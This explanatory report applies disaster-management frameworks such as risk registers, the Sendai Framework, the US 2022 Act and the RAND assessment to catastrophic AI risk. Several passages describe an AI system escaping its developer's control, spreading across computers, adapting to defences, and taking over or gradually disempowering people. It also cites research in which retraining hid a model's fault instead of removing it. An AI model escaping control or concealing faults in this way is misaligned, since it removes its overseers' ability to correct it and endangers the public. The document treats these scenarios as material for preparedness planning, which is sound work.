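# Applying disaster and crisis-management frameworks to AI and other emerging technologies

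## Global catastrophic risk and how disasters are managed

Disaster management means preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from events that overwhelm a community's normal ability to cope. Governments developed most of its methods for floods, earthquakes, epidemics and war. Over the past two decades, researchers have begun to apply those methods to dangers that could harm the whole world, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

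*Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that does serious harm to human well-being across the world. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe that killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's people, but governments survived and the population grew again. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to recover.

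This distinction depends more on permanence than on the number of deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk in 2002, also included outcomes that people survive, such as a misguided world government that permanently holds humanity back. He contrasted existential risks with harms that affect everyone but humanity can endure. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) cites his example of such a harm, the thinning of the ozone layer.

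The US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom did. In the U.S. Code, it means only the potential for human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make its own overthrow impossible would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but only a global catastrophe under US law, because people would still be alive.

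Writers also disagree about how severe a risk must be to count as a global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković brought the term into use with an edited volume in 2008, defining it roughly as any risk of serious damage to well-being worldwide. Others require the death of a significant fraction of humanity. COVID-19 is a borderline case, and whether it qualifies depends on the definition.

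A global catastrophe can also become an existential one. Willis and colleagues explain that if civilization collapsed, the survivors might lack the means to deflect an asteroid, or might be left with nuclear materials and pathogens that they could not handle safely. The ability to recover from a lesser disaster therefore provides some protection against extinction.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

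Disaster researchers split risk into parts. A *hazard* is anything that can do harm, such as a flooding river. *Exposure* is who and what is in its way. *Vulnerability* is how easily the hazard can harm them.

A river crests at the same height in two hypothetical towns, Highbank and Lowbank, each with 10,000 residents. Highbank has a levee, and its planners kept most houses off the low ground, so the water reaches 500 people. Lowbank has no levee and has built along the bank, so the water reaches 6,000. This is a difference in exposure. The towns also differ in vulnerability. People in Highbank get six hours' warning and can move upstairs, and one in a hundred of those the water reaches is seriously injured. Lowbank has single-storey houses, no warning system and a clinic with its generator in the basement, and one in twenty is seriously injured. Although the hazard is the same, Highbank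 has 5 serious injuries and Lowbank has 300.

The split is useful because each part has its own remedies, so Lowbank's mayor can reduce the risk even without being able to stop the rain. A reservoir upstream would reduce the hazard for both towns. Levees and building rules reduce exposure, and warnings, upper floors and a generator on the roof reduce vulnerability.

Some researchers add *response* as another part of risk, because what people do about a hazard can create new danger. If Highbank raises its levee, the river may run higher at Lowbank. Early work on global catastrophic risk made little use of these ideas. It weighed large hazards one at a time, as the philosopher Toby Ord did in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and critics have called this approach too simple. The criticism seems fair when it comes to planning, because a government can learn from a ranking of hazards what to fear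 but very little about where it is weak.

### The disaster cycle

Emergency managers usually describe their work as a cycle of four phases.

- *Prevention* stops a hazard from arising or keeps it from becoming a disaster. In Lowbank it might mean buying up the lowest houses and building a levee.
- *Preparedness* is everything done beforehand on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail: flood maps, sirens, stocks of clean water, agreements about who is in charge, and rehearsals.
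- *Response* covers the hours and days of the emergency itself, when crews evacuate streets, open shelters and restore power to the clinic.
- *Recovery* takes months or years. Residents rebuild, businesses reopen, and officials work out what went wrong.

The phases form a cycle because recovery leads into the next round of prevention. If Lowbank rebuilds the same houses on the same plots, it restores the exposure that caused the disaster. Voters are also most willing to pay for a levee just after a flood. In practice the phases overlap, and a country can be in several at once during a long emergency such as a pandemic.

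American officials use slightly different words. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *FEMA Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to reform the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists the phases as preparedness, response, recovery and mitigation. Mitigation here means lasting measures that reduce the harm from future disasters, so it covers much of what other countries call prevention. In climate policy, mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and the two meanings regularly cause confusion when specialists from different fields meet.

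### All-hazards planning

That bill would also have FEMA plan for "all hazards", natural and man-made. *All-hazards planning* means preparing for the consequences that many emergencies share. A flood, an earthquake and a cyberattack can each leave a city without power, water or working telephones. The city needs generators, tankers, radios and a chain of command in every case, so buying separate equipment for each cause would be wasteful.

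The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has applied the all-hazards idea to the largest risks. Its *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), by Rumtin Sepasspour, divides such policy into two types. Overarching policy manages global catastrophic risks as a set, through common risk assessments, warning protocols or recovery plans. Cross-cutting policy deals with one area of government, such as health, infrastructure or foreign relations, that affects or is affected by several of the risks. For instance, a health ministry that expands its hospitals' emergency capacity prepares for both a pandemic and the casualties of a war. Sepasspour argues that governments and researchers mostly work on one risk at a time and so miss measures that would help against several.

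All-hazards planning, which prepares for many kinds of disaster at once, works best for response and recovery, because that is where emergencies resemble each other. Prevention depends on the threat, since nothing that deflects an asteroid will stop a laboratory leak. A measure that helps in one disaster can also do harm in another, as when a crowded shelter that would save lives in a flood spreads infection in an epidemic. Planners therefore tend to write one general plan and attach annexes for particular threats. The US government does this in its Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which set out how federal departments work together in an emergency.

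### The Sendai Framework

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction is the main international agreement on disasters. UN member states adopted it in March 2015 at a conference in Sendai, Japan. It is voluntary and runs until 2030. States agree to understand their disaster risk, strengthen the institutions that govern it, invest in reducing it, and prepare well enough to respond effectively and rebuild in ways that leave people safer than before. They also agreed on seven global targets. Four are to reduce deaths, the number of people affected, economic losses, and damage to critical infrastructure and basic services. The other three are to increase the number of countries with national and local strategies, support for developing countries, and access to early warnings. Governments report their progress to the UN.

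The framework covers disasters from natural and man-made hazards, along with related environmental, technological and biological hazards, whether the disasters are frequent or rare, sudden or slow. It clearly includes dam failures and chemical plant explosions. The text does not mention AI, but a faulty AI system that shut down a region's electricity would plausibly count as a technological hazard.

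The terminology that the UN General Assembly endorsed for the Sendai Framework in 2017 excludes armed conflict from man-made hazards. A criminal cyberattack on a power grid would therefore fit the framework better than the same attack by an army, even though the people without electricity would need the same help. The framework also does not oblige a state to warn its neighbours that a dangerous technology is out of control. For AI, it is mostly useful for the domestic practices it encourages, such as assessing risks across departments and keeping a national strategy up to date.

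### Who the experts are

The study of global catastrophe is a small and fairly young academic field. It grew out of the fear of nuclear weapons after 1945 but became a distinct field in the 2000s, around Bostrom's 2002 paper and his 2008 volume with Ćirković. Several institutes followed. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford has since closed, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, GCRI and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters remain. The Alliance studies how to feed people when a catastrophe cuts food production. These groups define and classify risks, estimate their probabilities and propose policies.

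Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, made the first systematic count of the literature. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that mentions global catastrophic risk or existential risk, and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cite the same references and discarded irrelevant groups, such as medical papers that use "existential risk" in another sense. This left about 1,100 documents in ten groups. AI had the most publications, followed closely by climate change. Output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, which is still very few for a subject of this size.

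Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60 per cent of publications on global catastrophic risk, and very few authors come from outside the rich countries of the OECD. About three quarters of authors are men. No journal covers the whole field. Jehn and colleagues recommend closer ties with neighbouring subjects, including policy and the study of systemic risk (failures that spread through connected systems). These gaps make it harder to borrow from disaster management, because so few of the people who would have to carry out a plan write about the risks.

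Nuclear war does not form its own cluster in the review, probably because of how the search worked. It found only documents that use the field's own vocabulary, and scholars had been writing about nuclear war for decades before that vocabulary existed. It missed most research on floods and epidemics for the same reason. The 3,437 documents show how far two terms have spread, but the body of knowledge relevant to global catastrophe is much larger.

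RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has a division for global and emerging risks. The division includes a centre on AI, security and technology and another on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. RAND writes studies for officials who have decisions to make, including the assessment that the 2022 Act required.

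Government experts keep *risk registers*, lists of serious risks scored for likelihood and impact. Britain's Cabinet Office has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, since 2008. The Dutch and Norwegian governments, among others, run similar exercises. Local emergency planners use such lists to decide what to prepare for. But registers usually look only a few years ahead, so the rare, extreme risks that academics study tend to score low on likelihood or be left out.

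### The US Act of 2022

In December 2022 Congress tried to join these two kinds of expertise by law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed as part of the annual defence bill, required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk. The threats it lists are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "emerging technologies", a phrase that officials have taken to include AI. A report on the assessment was due within a year and then every ten years. Congress wanted expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over the next ten.

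The Act also requires the Secretary to add to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan an annex with a strategy for keeping the civilian population safe and supplied after a catastrophe. The strategy must cover basic needs, cooperation with states, tribes, companies and charities, relief agreements with allies, and ways to make households less dependent on government aid. The Secretary must plan for a situation in which several kinds of critical infrastructure are down at once, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the military cannot help much. This is all-hazards planning, since the law describes the country's condition without specifying what caused it.

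FEMA was to test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of the annex, and the Secretary was to report the lessons to Congress within a year of the exercise. The drafting is flawed because the annex itself has no deadline, so neither later deadline applies until the annex is written.

RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. It was due on 23 December 2023, but RAND announced it about ten months late, on 31 October 2024, in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). Willis and colleagues, who wrote the assessment, described their analysis as a foundation for the Act's other requirements. As of October 2026 there appears to be no public annex, exercise or report of lessons. Operational plans can stay internal, so an unpublished draft may exist, but nothing suggests that anyone has tested one.

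The Act gave the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, an earlier version of the bill would have created a committee to judge whether the government's continuity plans were adequate for each risk and to write the response strategy, but the enacted Act has no such committee.

During 2025, FEMA went through three acting administrators and lost nearly 10 per cent of its staff, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of FEMA* (2025), while the president and the Secretary of Homeland Security called for its dissolution. A presidential review council delivered its final recommendations in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that these and the House reform bill would both give the states more of the work. That may suit ordinary floods and storms, but it fits poorly with the annex, which must cover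 disasters in which the states can no longer do the job.

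## What carries over from natural disasters to AI, and what does not

Emergency planners for AI must decide early which parts of disaster practice to borrow. Emergency managers learned most of their methods from floods, storms and earthquakes, and some of those methods work only because of how these hazards behave. The 2022 Act made the US government compare natural and technological threats by requiring a single assessment of both.

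### Six hazards side by side

Willis and colleagues made that assessment for RAND by reviewing published research. For each hazard they summarised the most serious consequences, the likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise society and infrastructure or disempower people | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
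| Asteroid or comet | Worldwide destruction, possible extinction | City-sized damage about every 100 years; country-sized, every 100,000; global, every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
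| Climate change | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C, less than 1 per cent | Good near-term predictions, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death, economic and social disruption | No single figure; human behaviour raises it | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | Damage to climate and ecosystems, then social instability | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on when, where and with what global effects |

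The asteroid figures are the kind a planner would like to have for every hazard. Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, they imply roughly a one-in-four chance that an object about 30 metres wide strikes somewhere on Earth, most probably over sea or empty land. The chance of a strike that devastates the whole planet is about three in a million, and the chance of a supervolcano eruption is about one in 500. Officials can weigh numbers like these against the cost of a telescope or a food reserve.

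Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war range too widely to support any budget. Governments have still planned for it since the 1950s because scientists know what a warhead does to a city, which is enough to decide where to put shelters and how much food to store. Planners can often prepare for an event without knowing how likely it is, but preparing is much harder without knowing its consequences.

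The risks from AI are "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system works, and Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the consequences either. Part of the difficulty is that AI has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid or a virus harms people directly, whereas AI does harm through something else, as when someone uses it to design a toxic molecule or a faulty decision-support system leads a president to believe that missiles are on their way. They thought that AI could worsen several existing dangers, but they saw too little evidence to expect it to cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. They also found no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could happen in that time.

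The literature search ended in September 2023. That hardly matters for volcanoes, whose geological record changes slowly, but AI systems and the research on them have changed a great deal since. A government using the AI row today would be relying on a judgement about much weaker models.

### The cell marked "not applicable"

Willis and colleagues also listed what governments could do about each hazard, using a framework by the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan that runs from preventing an event to recovering from it. The table below shortens their entries and merges the two preventive steps into one column.

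| Hazard | Prevent or interrupt | Reduce severity | Respond and recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Build safe systems; pause development until safety protocols exist; keep human oversight; monitor systems and roll them back | (empty) | Not applicable |
| Asteroid or comet | Deflect or break up the object | Warnings, evacuation | Coordinated planetary defence, evacuation plans |
| Nuclear war | Fewer weapons, lower tensions, missile defence | Shelters, evacuation, dispersal of targets | Stores of food and medicine, continuity of government |
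| Climate change | Lower emissions, experimental geoengineering | Technology, regulation, changes in behaviour | Existing response and recovery on a larger scale |
| Severe pandemic | Safer laboratories, less encroachment on habitats, vaccination | Preparedness, public confidence in institutions | Faster medical countermeasures, better communication |
| Supervolcano | No credible options | Warnings, evacuation, untested geoengineering | Evacuation, disaster recovery, replacement resources |

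AI is the only hazard for which the paper lists no response and recovery measures, and it lists nothing under severity for AI either. For other hazards, the paper includes unproven methods. Its measures for supervolcanoes include stratospheric tents and "sky bots" to contain the erupted material, with a note that such ideas are theoretical and untested.

All-hazards planning works because recovery mostly does not depend on how a disaster came about. This weakens the case for leaving AI out of a review of how society might recover from catastrophe because it could lead there by too many undefined pathways for the review to be practical or even feasible.

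The AI chapter of the assessment also describes in some detail how AI might help someone design a pathogen, push a nuclear crisis towards war with false information, or give attackers a way to cause widespread power cuts. For pandemics and nuclear war, the assessment already recommends faster medical countermeasures, food stores and plans to keep the government running, all of which would be just as useful if AI had contributed to the disaster. According to the closing chapter, societal resilience, government capacity and civil defence would help against many, possibly all, of the six risks. The assessment also advises governments to test strategies for AI against a wide range of scenarios. This advice is hard to reconcile with "not applicable".

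Some of the gap comes from how the paper sorts the measures. It classes the ability to roll back an AI system as a way to interrupt the risk, although engineers would use it during an emergency and most people would call that part of the response. RAND researchers have since outlined an emergency response to loss of control, so the subject can be analyzed.

The objection about pathways is much stronger for the most extreme outcomes. If AI systems had taken over the work of governments and armies, nobody can say who would organise a recovery or with what resources. A single entry for AI does not distinguish that case from a blackout. An official who accepted the table as it stands when drafting the Act's annexes would also have nothing to write under AI.

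### Four emergencies compared

The six-hazard comparison covers how much planners know about each danger. To choose which practices to borrow, they also need to know how an emergency unfolds. The next table compares an earthquake, a pandemic, a large cyberattack and a *loss of control*, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. Several of the entries for AI are judgements, since there is little experience to draw on.

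| | Earthquake | Pandemic | Large cyberattack | Loss of control of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record | Centuries of records, plus geological traces | Several in the past century or so | A few decades, none of it on a catastrophic scale | Short, with no catastrophic case |
| Warning time | Seconds, from sensors near the epicentre | Days to weeks, if doctors notice the first cases | Often none, though intruders may have hidden in the network for months | Unknown; signs may appear in the developer's tests or logs |
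| Geographical limits | Shaking fades with distance | None in the end, but it travels with people | None; it follows shared software | None; a model can run wherever there are suitable computers |
| Does it react to the defence? | No | Yes, by evolving | Yes, because attackers change tactics | Possibly, and perhaps faster than people can |
| Do responders depend on what has failed? | In the damaged area, but outside crews do not | Partly, as nurses and drivers fall ill | Often, if they share the same networks | Probably, if they use the same models or cloud services |
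| Who holds the means to stop it? | Nobody | Health agencies, vaccine makers, the public | Network owners, software firms, security agencies | The developer and the companies that supply computing power |

Misuse of AI belongs largely in the middle columns. Using AI to make a pathogen could cause a pandemic, and using it to break into a power company is a cyberattack, though perhaps a faster or larger one than before.

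Practices for looking after people once harm has occurred carry over almost unchanged, because they reduce vulnerability whatever the hazard. Lowbank's clinic should move its generator out of the basement even if the town comes to worry more about cyberattacks than floods. Planners should also check that the equipment works on its own, since a generator is little help in a cyberattack if its controls need an internet connection.

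Monitoring would have to work differently for AI. Seismologists run their own instruments and publish the readings within minutes. The first sign that an AI system had escaped its developer's control would probably be in that company's records, where no public agency could see it, and the company might have commercial or legal reasons to delay reporting it. The law would therefore have to require companies to report such signs.

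Mutual aid depends on some places being unaffected. After an earthquake, crews from undamaged towns drive in with working equipment. In early 2020, countries that would normally have helped one another competed for the same masks, because the pandemic had reached all of them. A fault in a widely used AI system could likewise disable every fire service that relied on it. Planners would have to look for helpers who do not rely on that system, such as a region that uses different software or retired staff who remember the paper procedures.

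Flood plans can be public because publishing them does not affect the flood. A plan against an opponent who could read it and adapt to it needs a confidential part, but secrecy makes preparation harder because local officials cannot rehearse instructions they have never seen.

A few standard practices do not carry over to AI at all. Engineers design levees for a flood of a given frequency, such as one expected once in a hundred years, but nobody can give such a frequency for AI disasters. Evacuation maps have no equivalent either, because software has no danger area for people to leave. The nearest substitute would be a list of the essential services that rely on each AI model and data centre.

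The disaster cycle also assumes that the hazard ends before rebuilding begins, as when floodwater recedes. If an uncontrolled AI system may still be running, restoring a network could give it somewhere new to run. Recovery then has to wait for containment, and officials may have to keep hospitals and water supplies going for weeks without the systems that normally support them.

Pandemics and cyberattacks are closer models for AI than earthquakes, mainly because they spread. Suppose a program doubles the number of computers it occupies every day, starting from one. Responders who act after five days have 32 machines to deal with, and those who act after ten days have 1,024. Delay after an earthquake also leads to deaths, but the earthquake does not keep growing while officials decide who is in charge. Public health officials and computer security teams have learned to isolate first and investigate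 afterwards, at the risk of shutting something down unnecessarily, and AI planners would need to do the same.

Neither pandemics nor cyberattacks are a complete model for AI. A virus evolves but doesn't plan, and human attackers plan but can lose their nerve, run out of money or go to prison. Software firms respond to a cyberattack with a patch, but Willis and colleagues point out that correcting an AI model would probably require retraining, which takes time and money and may not work. They cite early research in which retraining hid a fault instead of removing it.

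### Hazards that can grow to a global scale

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council keep a catalogue of 302 hazards, ranging from flash floods to pesticides. In a briefing note for UNDRR, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which of these hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They reviewed the literature, held two expert consultations and surveyed specialists from groups linked to UNDRR, using 254 of the responses.

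The authors ranked hazards by how far the respondents agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought that it could escalate. Flash floods split the respondents, with 38 who thought so and 39 who did not. After dropping any hazard with fewer than five responses, the authors kept the ten with the highest agreement:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes stop responding to drugs
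- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- disruption of infrastructure
- failures of, or attacks on, internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

AI could not be on the list because the catalogue did not include it. Respondents named it, along with climate change, as a missing driver of global risk. Stauffer and colleagues describe AI as a transformative process that can create or worsen other hazards, which is close to RAND's view, but they also call it an existential risk in its own right.

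The survey is weak evidence about likelihood because it measures agreement among respondents, and a handful of answers was enough for a hazard to qualify. Algal blooms made the list, although the damage described in the paper (dead fish, poisoned seafood and losses for fish farms) falls far short of killing a tenth of humanity, the paper's rough threshold for a global catastrophe. The paper does not claim that the list is complete or in order of importance, and uses it mainly to look for features that dangerous hazards share.

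Researchers have identified ten features that escalating hazards can have. Such hazards can grow exponentially, reach several continents at once, set off failures across many sectors, change societies irreversibly and overwhelm the existing capacity to respond. They can also erode trust between countries, behave unpredictably, require several governments to act together, originate in technology and lack precedent. An earthquake has perhaps two or three of these features, while an AI catastrophe could plausibly have all ten. A hazard can escalate without having all of them. For example, drug resistance spreads slowly, and volcanic eruptions do not originate in technology.

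Stauffer and colleagues match each feature to a weakness in how governments manage risk and a past disaster that exposed it. The World Health Organization and the affected countries were slow to recognise the Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014, which grew to more than 28,000 cases and killed over 11,000 people. In 2011, two research groups independently made strains of bird flu that spread more easily between mammals, and the debate over how to govern such work came after the experiments.

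The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 may be the most useful of their examples for AI. BP and the authorities initially underestimated the leak, and several attempts to stop it failed. BP also had the equipment and many of the specialists, as an AI developer would, so the US government had to direct a private firm whose interests differed from its own. Officials get little practice at this in natural disasters.

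One proposal is for governments to identify "circuit-breakers", actions that slow or stop a disaster while it is still growing. Another is that the central parts of government should probably take charge of global catastrophic risks, instead of adding them to the workload of disaster agencies, as the 2022 Act did. Central leadership makes sense for AI, since FEMA has no authority over data centres and does not conduct diplomacy. FEMA and the states would still deliver water and generators, so they and the central bodies would need to agree on how to work together before an emergency began.

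### Harm that builds up gradually

Disaster practice assumes that something happens on a particular day. Some researchers think the worst harm from AI may instead build up over years. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative case, AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

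*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power to AI without a sudden shock. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even when each system does what its owner wants. The changes can also reinforce one another. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens, and citizens with less political influence find it harder to change how the economy works.

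Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the RAND assessment, holds a similar view. On an expert panel that RAND described in its newsletter, he said his concern was "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time", and he compared AI to climate change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps the steps from hazard to harm. The distinction helps planners because the two risks offer different opportunities to intervene. Responders can try to shut down a system that suddenly escapes, but a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines has no obvious moment at which to step in.

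In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a background review for the UN study, Sundaram and Mani (2025) explain that early writers on catastrophe tended to follow a single chain of causes, for example from nuclear war to firestorms, soot and famine. More recent researchers study how failures spread through complex, connected systems. Willis and colleagues give this newer approach some support in the RAND assessment, where they write that whether AI's disruption of economies and governments becomes a global catastrophe will depend more on how weak and connected those systems are than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

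Emergency managers have some experience with slow hazards. In many places, drought officials watch reservoir levels and impose stricter limits on water use as the levels fall. Governments could do the same for AI by agreeing in advance on indicators, such as the share of benefit decisions that no official reviews or the number of power stations that cannot run without an AI system, and on what to do when one crosses a threshold. The method is harder to apply to AI because people will disagree about how much human influence is enough, whereas anyone can read a water gauge. Each step towards dependence on AI also brings savings, which a falling reservoir does not. The officials who would have to give the warning may themselves rely on the AI systems.

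Antimicrobial resistance is a warning about how governments treat threats that kill gradually. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that bacterial resistance was associated with 4.95 million deaths in 2019, yet few people think of it as an emergency. British officials call such problems *chronic risks*, which continuously erode security or welfare over years, as opposed to *acute risks*, which are sudden events that need an emergency response.

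One reason to doubt the gradual view is that slow harm gives people time to notice and correct it, as they did with unsafe factories and adulterated food. The case for accumulative catastrophe also rests mainly on argument rather than evidence so far, and almost any social problem that involves AI could qualify as part of it, which would leave emergency planners with too much to cover. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that factory workers won safer conditions because employers needed their labour and politicians needed their votes, and that people stand to lose this leverage. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will still have the power to correct the harm once it is obvious.

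Kasirzadeh's version is easier for disaster planners to accommodate. Her scenario ends in a shock, so keeping hospitals open and water running would still help, and might stop the shock from becoming a collapse. An emergency agency can do very little about the version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there may never be a point at which anyone would call it for help. The officials best placed to act are those who write tax, labour and election law, and hardly any of them see their work as disaster prevention.

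## Writing the scenarios

A scenario describes one possible emergency in enough detail for a planner to work out what people would have to do. It is not a forecast, and nobody in Lowbank expects the river to rise at two in the morning on a public holiday while the clinic's only electrician is abroad. But a planner who writes that scenario down will ask who else can start the generator, a question that a table of flood probabilities would probably not prompt.

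Scenarios suit sudden emergencies better than slow harms. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a library of AI scenarios for governments to plan with, choosing ones with a clear trigger or tangible harm where possible.

### The reasonable worst case

British officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for the risks in the National Risk Register. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local government then challenge the draft, partly to guard against groupthink.

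This approach gives planners one scenario per risk, severe enough to test them but not so severe that preparing for it would be hopeless or ruinously expensive. Because officials write all the scenarios to the same standard, a minister can compare a flood with a power cut. The weakness is that officials must decide early what counts as highly unlikely, and anything they leave out will be missing from every plan built on the scenario.

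That happened with pandemics. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations failed to anticipate the spread by people without symptoms that defined COVID-19. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and one in ten of those infections comes from somebody without symptoms. If everyone who feels ill stays at home and infects nobody, each case leads to only 0.3 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If half of the infections come from people without symptoms, the same measure leaves 1.5 new cases per case, and the outbreak keeps growing. A country facing the first disease mainly needs sick pay and good advice, while the second also requires mass testing and contact tracing.

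Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this omission made the British response ineffective. That probably puts too much weight on one scenario, since the official COVID-19 inquiry examined British preparedness much more widely. But the omission did leave planners without a reason to prepare for large-scale testing.

The register now assumes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". In this scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and health and care services are under heavy pressure for several years. The guide warns that the share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen. This is an improvement, because planners cannot know in advance how an unidentified virus will behave. The one-half figure counts only people who fall ill, however, so planners still need a separate assumption about how many others would spread the disease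 without knowing it.

AI fits awkwardly into this system. The UK government classes it as a chronic risk and assesses it by a different method from acute risks such as floods and attacks. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks could make it worse. For example, the 2026 register has a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, and the guide notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier for less skilled people to carry out. A planner could include an AI-assisted attack on a water company under that entry. An AI system that nobody controls is harder to place, because AI would then be the emergency itself rather than something that worsens another risk.

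### What breaks, how it spreads and who failed to stop it

Scenario writers can come up with scenarios that no existing list contains by asking three questions from *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018): which critical system breaks down, how does the harm spread around the world, and how do people fail to prevent or limit it? A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper's examples range from the climate and the cells of the human body to food supply, health care and utilities.

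In one example, an asteroid hits Earth because people lack the technology to deflect it. Winds carry the dust from the impact around the world, and the dust blocks the sunlight that the food system depends on. A cyberattack spreads through digital networks instead. It could shut down health and security systems and disrupt mines and power plants at the speed of digital communication, and faster still if the malicious program copied itself.

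Asking which safeguards failed distinguishes scenarios that otherwise look alike. One pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory let a virus escape. Hospitals would see the same kind of patients in both cases, but different officials would have to prevent a recurrence. Failures can also lie in how institutions are set up. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. An AI scenario could include a similar conflict of interest, in a ministry that both regulates AI companies and courts their investment.

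Avin and colleagues give three uses for their classification. It shows where threats overlap. For example, an asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all dim the sun, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. It also indicates which specialists to call and draws attention to combinations that nobody has studied. But it supplies only the components of a scenario, not their order or timing, and responders need to know whether they have an hour or a month.

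### Following the chain of events

Pathway modelling describes a risk as a sequence of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In its cyber example, the hazard is an AI model that is good at breaking into computers, the event is an attack, and the consequence is damage to infrastructure or supply chains. Setting out the steps in order shows where people could intervene. Developers can limit what the model is able to do, network owners can strengthen their defences, and governments can limit the damage once an attack succeeds.

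The best stage at which to act depends on the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example of gradual loss of control in which the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work. Most people want such AI, so nearly all the measures come later, in how society absorbs it. For sudden loss of control, the useful measures come mainly before anyone builds the system. The paper takes its example pathway for this risk from a work of fiction, because people who worry about sudden loss of control seldom spell out its physical steps. The paper traces only one path for each risk and doesn't estimate probability or severity, so a planner who prepared only for that path would repeat the influenza mistake.

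Some disasters happen even though every part works as designed. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making look for ways this could happen using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and Mylius (2025) proposes using it for AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and trace what could cause the unsafe action.

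An action can be unsafe in four ways. Imagine a dam above Lowbank whose operator can open the gates to lower the reservoir:

- The operator does not open the gates, and the water comes over the top.
- The operator opens them when the river below is already full, and floods the town.
- The operator opens them too late, so that the release and the storm arrive together.
- The operator leaves them open too long, and the region runs short of water in summer.

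No gate has jammed in any of these cases. A list of broken parts would have missed all of them.

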